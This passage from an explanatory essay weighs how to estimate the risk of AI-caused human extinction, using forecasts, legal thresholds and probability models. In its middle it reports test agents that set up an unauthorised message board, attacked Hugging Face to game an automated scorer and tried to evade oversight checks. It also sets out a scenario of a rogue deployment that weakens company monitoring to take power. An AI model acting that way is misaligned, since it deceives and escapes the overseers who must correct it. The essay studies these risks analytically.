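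This is the weakest part of his case. Impressions from conversations are poor evidence of how people would act, and even if he is right about the developers, at least 90 percent of people would not go along willingly. They would have votes, laws and, for some time, most of the world's property. They would also have years to respond to a gradual process, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so. Levin's expectation that people would fight back is more convincing if the planet is visibly becoming unlivable than if the economy slowly stops serving them.

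Critch's 50 percent and Greenblatt's 25 percent are also estimates for different events. Greenblatt does not count it as takeover if AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. Much of what Critch fears could happen that way, so an assessor who adopted Greenblatt's estimate would still need a separate one for gradual automation.

On the slow route, no AI has to be able to defeat an army or deceive a government, so C almost drops out of the calculation. An assessor instead has to measure whether machines could sustain an economy without people, and whether people would lose the economic or political power to change course. Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve only humans, because their owners would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He has founded a health care company partly for this reason.

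## How the estimate compares with today's AI systems and with forecasts

After roughly estimating what extinction would take, an assessor compares the estimate with what AI systems can do. Showing that extinction is out of reach takes much less evidence than showing that it is within reach, because it is enough to show that the agent lacks one thing it must have. To show that extinction is within reach, the assessor has to show that the agent has everything it needs at the same time and that existing defences would fail.

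Tests of AI models are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, because a model that fails a task may have the ability but lack time or the right tools, or it may fail on purpose. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

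### What today's systems have shown

According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. This is the broadest assessment available, but it predates the strongest current models. It concerns takeover, so it applies to extinction only where a loss of control would lead to it. It does not cover what a state or a small group could do with an AI that obeyed them.

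In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and in its evidence that the models were well-intentioned. The review was fairly light because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed its publication.

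Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so the risk of extinction from a given source can't be higher than the risk of any catastrophe from that source. But a judgement that the risk is low because capabilities are limited has to be reassessed whenever those capabilities grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The review therefore bears on the ability part of the threshold, and only for models that existed in July. It doesn't measure how far those models were from being able to kill everyone.

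The evidence about coordination has changed the most. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

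The agents built something like an organisation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing power when its budget was running out. While active, the successor issued roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results.

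This supports part of Karnofsky's assumption that separate AI systems would coordinate, because these agents did so without anyone arranging it and sometimes to their own disadvantage. But their shared aim was much smaller than overthrowing humanity. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they tried to get a passing grade anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, although OpenAI had not set one up as far as the investigators know.

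Activity on the board fell sharply within five days, after many of the agents' runs had ended. We can therefore learn little from the incident about whether agents could keep to a common plan for years, and nothing about whether they could build or maintain machines. People supplied all the computing the agents used. The investigators also warn that their data omitted a small part of the activity and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

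Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still found the incident alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier and writes that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs inside an AI company without its knowledge. Such a group might recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work. It could then seize power once governments and armed forces depended on the company's systems. METR had already judged in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

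Cotra's "50%" measures how far agents' behaviour has changed in the scale of their cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover. The later steps in her account also depend on how much work companies and governments hand over to AI. One reader listed several ways agents might complete a takeover and doubted that most would be available within six months, but another pointed out that Cotra's six months referred only to the first step. The incident suggests that taking control may require less capability than it seemed to, but it gives no new information about how an agent in control could reach every survivor.

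The incident is also relevant to the RAND study's second requirement, control over key physical systems. Agents that can break into another company's computers have made some progress towards meeting it. But these agents were looking for information about a scorer, so the attack didn't test what an intruder could do with machinery.

None of this evidence concerns physical production. A model can be excellent at programming, organising and hacking and still have hardly any machines of its own. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be able to maintain itself without people, but both believe it can't do so now. This inability is the best reason to conclude that the threshold is still some way off for an AI that aims to outlast humanity, and it holds even if models are far more capable than current tests show.

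The reassurance from a shortage of machines doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to die, or to people who use AI as a tool. In those cases, the main reassurance is that scattered and isolated communities are hard to reach. This is less certain, because how hard they are to reach depends on the kind of attack.

### Where laws and companies draw their lines

News that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold almost always refers to a threshold set by a law or a company's safety policy, and these are far below extinction. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which the company defines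 as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Line | Number of people | Today's population divided by that number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | About 164 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | A few million |
| Sotala's catastrophic risk | 10 million killed | 820 |
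| Bostrom's devastation of civilization | 1.2 billion killed | About 7 |

Low thresholds make sense for a law. Fifty deaths would be a disaster that a government ought to prevent, and developers can investigate whether a model might contribute to one. A warning is also more useful if it comes long before the worst outcome. But the wording "materially contribute" means that a model can meet the definition by helping a person who does most of the work. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a model is close to causing extinction, which would involve far more deaths and, for a model acting alone, no such person to help.

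The lines are more informative when a system stays below them. If a model couldn't materially contribute to killing 50 people, it is very unlikely to be able to kill everyone in an attack. This reasoning fails for Critch's slow route to extinction, in which the economy gradually stops serving people. That route might involve no single incident, so a law based on deaths per incident might never apply.

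Some company thresholds concern something other than deaths, such as Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July 2026 were low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. These judgements are consistent because being good at AI research doesn't give a model factories or let it reach isolated communities, though it could shorten the time before more capable models exist. An assessor who learns that a company's models have crossed this kind of threshold should review the estimate sooner, without necessarily raising it.

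Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did for two kinds of capability between its previous risk report and the one of August 2026. A model that crosses the new threshold might not have crossed the old one, or vice versa, so two announcements are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

### Forecasts

The most widely circulated forecasts are personal guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios lists several. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10 and 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said between 10 and 20 percent, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

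Some of these people were estimating different outcomes, and it is often unclear whether a figure describes what AI could do or what it will do. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has this ambiguity. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, the chance that it actually does so is at most 10 percent and might be much lower.

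The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on which the *Lancet* commission drew, was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and exchanged written arguments to try to persuade each other. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. They defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, although some estimates of the minimum viable population are lower.

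The table shows the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the forecasters thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the result is about 18 percent for AI and 2 percent for nuclear weapons. For the experts, it is 25 percent and 7 percent. These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any particular forecaster. Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was very unlikely to kill everyone, as RAND later concluded, and that an AI catastrophe was more likely to do so.

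Participants who gave low figures for AI argued that killing every human is extremely hard, since some people live in very remote places, and that it is unclear why an AI would make the effort. The first argument explains why extinction is less likely than catastrophe, but remoteness would protect people less from industrial expansion than from an attack that has to find them.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the near-term forecasts that year, it found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and it found no clear relation between a participant's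 accuracy and their view of the long-term risk.

This is a good reason to distrust the low forecasts where they depended on slow progress in AI. It doesn't affect the argument about remote communities, because skill at mathematics doesn't make people easier to reach. Someone updating the tournament's figures should therefore raise the chance that AI acquires the necessary abilities, but consider separately whether the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone has changed.

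Time periods make these forecasts hard to compare. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers a decade, while the tournament covered most of a century. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade from now until 2100, the total would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54,

or 54 percent. The real risk would probably not stay constant, but his view is much further from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent than the two published numbers suggest.

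### Starting from comparable cases

Another way to forecast is to collect events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI, known as a reference class, and see how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this with multiple reference classes for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans. The results are meant as priors, or starting points to adjust in light of other arguments. The table gives some of the figures for the chance of extinction over fifty years.

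| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious incidents involving AI so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of reference class matters enormously. Each class is open to an obvious objection. The alleged threats include asteroids and exploding stars, which don't pursue goals, whereas an AI might. The animals that died out after humans arrived could not understand what was happening or organise a response, but people could.

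The row for inventions looks like history but depends heavily on an assumption. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, and a forecaster has to decide how much reassurance to take from that. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives an expected rate after n harmless inventions of

0.5 / (n + 1).

The formula gives 0.6 percent if we count about 80 threatening inventions separately, but roughly 6 percent if we group the same inventions into about seven categories. The estimate also can never reach zero, however many inventions turn out to be harmless. Another difficulty is that nobody would be around to record an extinction, so every record anyone examines will show none.

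The result also depends on the type of average. For species that died out after a more capable one appeared, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 percent and the geometric average is 0.5 percent. The ordinary average is higher because large estimates influence it more. For example, the ordinary average of 50 percent and 0.01 percent is about 25 percent, while their geometric average is about 0.7 percent.

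Across the classes, Freitas-Groff finds priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03 and 4 percent depending on the method. The priors for AI control of the resources now available to humans range from 5 to 60 percent, with means of about 16 to 26 percent. The lowest mean for control is about four times the highest mean for extinction.

This is the study's most useful result here because it holds across very different methods. It supports the view that AI gaining a great deal of control is much more likely than AI killing everyone. But the figures for control mostly describe an expected share of resources, which is not quite the same as the probability of a takeover, because AI could run 20 percent of the economy on behalf of people who remained in charge. Freitas-Groff expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment,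 to lie between the two sets of figures, and calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Forecasters who agree about the facts can still reach different answers if they combine those facts differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two basic ways to combine them. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential risk from power-seeking AI is conjunctive, with six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, which is how Nate Soares describes the risk.

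Suppose that one assessor thinks a disaster requires five steps and gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The result is

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percent. Another assessor sees three independent routes to the same disaster and gives each only a 5 percent chance. The probability that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percent. The second assessor used much smaller numbers and got an answer more than four times as high.

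Both arrangements are easy to abuse, even by accident. If the first assessor split each step into two and gave each of the ten a 50 percent chance, the answer would fall to 0.1 percent. To keep the answer the same, each half-step would need a chance of about 71 percent. If the second assessor split each route into two and gave each of the six a 5 percent chance, the answer would rise to 26 percent. People tend to avoid extreme numbers, so listing more steps usually makes a disaster look less likely, and listing more routes usually makes it look more likely.

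Each step also assumes that the earlier ones have already happened, which is easy to forget. An AI that had already taken over its developer and deceived its overseers would probably be more capable than the AI someone might imagine today. Later steps, such as evading a determined effort to shut it down, would then be more likely than they seem now.

Extinction needs a mixture of the two arrangements, because many routes lead into the same late stages. Take the three routes above and suppose, again with invented numbers, that each 5 percent is only the chance that a dangerous process begins. If intervention fails half the time, and one in ten of the resulting catastrophes kills everyone, the probabilities are:

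| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A dangerous process begins | 14% |
| It becomes a catastrophe | 7% |
| It causes extinction | 0.7% |

Adding more routes would raise all three figures, but improving humanity's ability to survive a catastrophe would lower only the last. A critic who thinks 0.7 percent is wrong can therefore say whether the mistake is in the number of routes, the chance of stopping them or the chance that some people survive.

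Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a destructive aim.

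Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of destruction is about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, it is about 66 percent. The philosophers argue that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories of survival.

The arithmetic supports slightly more optimism than that conclusion suggests. With four layers, each needs to work only about 68 percent of the time to bring the risk below 1 percent. However, each layer has to be that reliable when the earlier ones have already failed. A very capable and deceptive AI might both hide its goals during training and escape detection afterwards, so a single cause could defeat the last two layers.

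Cappelen and colleagues also use a broader outcome than extinction, since their "existential risk" includes a drastic and lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. They note that a stricter definition would give a lower probability. They define extremely powerful AI by its ability to threaten humanity's survival in this broad sense, so their model has no separate layer for the physical difficulty of killing everyone. Anyone adapting the model to extinction would need to add one.

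### Common errors

Most mistakes in these estimates leave some visible trace in the argument, and people on both sides of the debate make them.

| Error | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Changing the outcome partway through | The conclusion is about extinction, but the evidence is about collapse, takeover or "doom" |
| Answering a question about ability with one about motive | The argument that AI couldn't kill everyone is that it would have no reason to |
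| Treating 99 percent of deaths as nearly extinction | Nobody explains what happens to the remaining 82 million people |
| Treating linked events as independent | The risk almost vanishes when someone adds another refuge, safeguard or step, without any check for a common cause |
| Letting the length of the list decide the answer | The total changes when the same steps or routes are divided differently |
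| Treating a test result as power in the world | The argument goes from a score to a global disaster without mentioning machines, energy or human helpers |
| Treating a legal or company line as the threshold for extinction | The word "catastrophic" appears without the number of deaths that defines it |
| Treating a failed search as proof of safety | The argument doesn't say how likely the searchers were to find a route if one existed |
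| Dropping a condition | A figure that assumes a takeover reappears as the overall chance of extinction |
| Leaving out the date | The estimate doesn't say which AI systems, which defences or how many years it covers |
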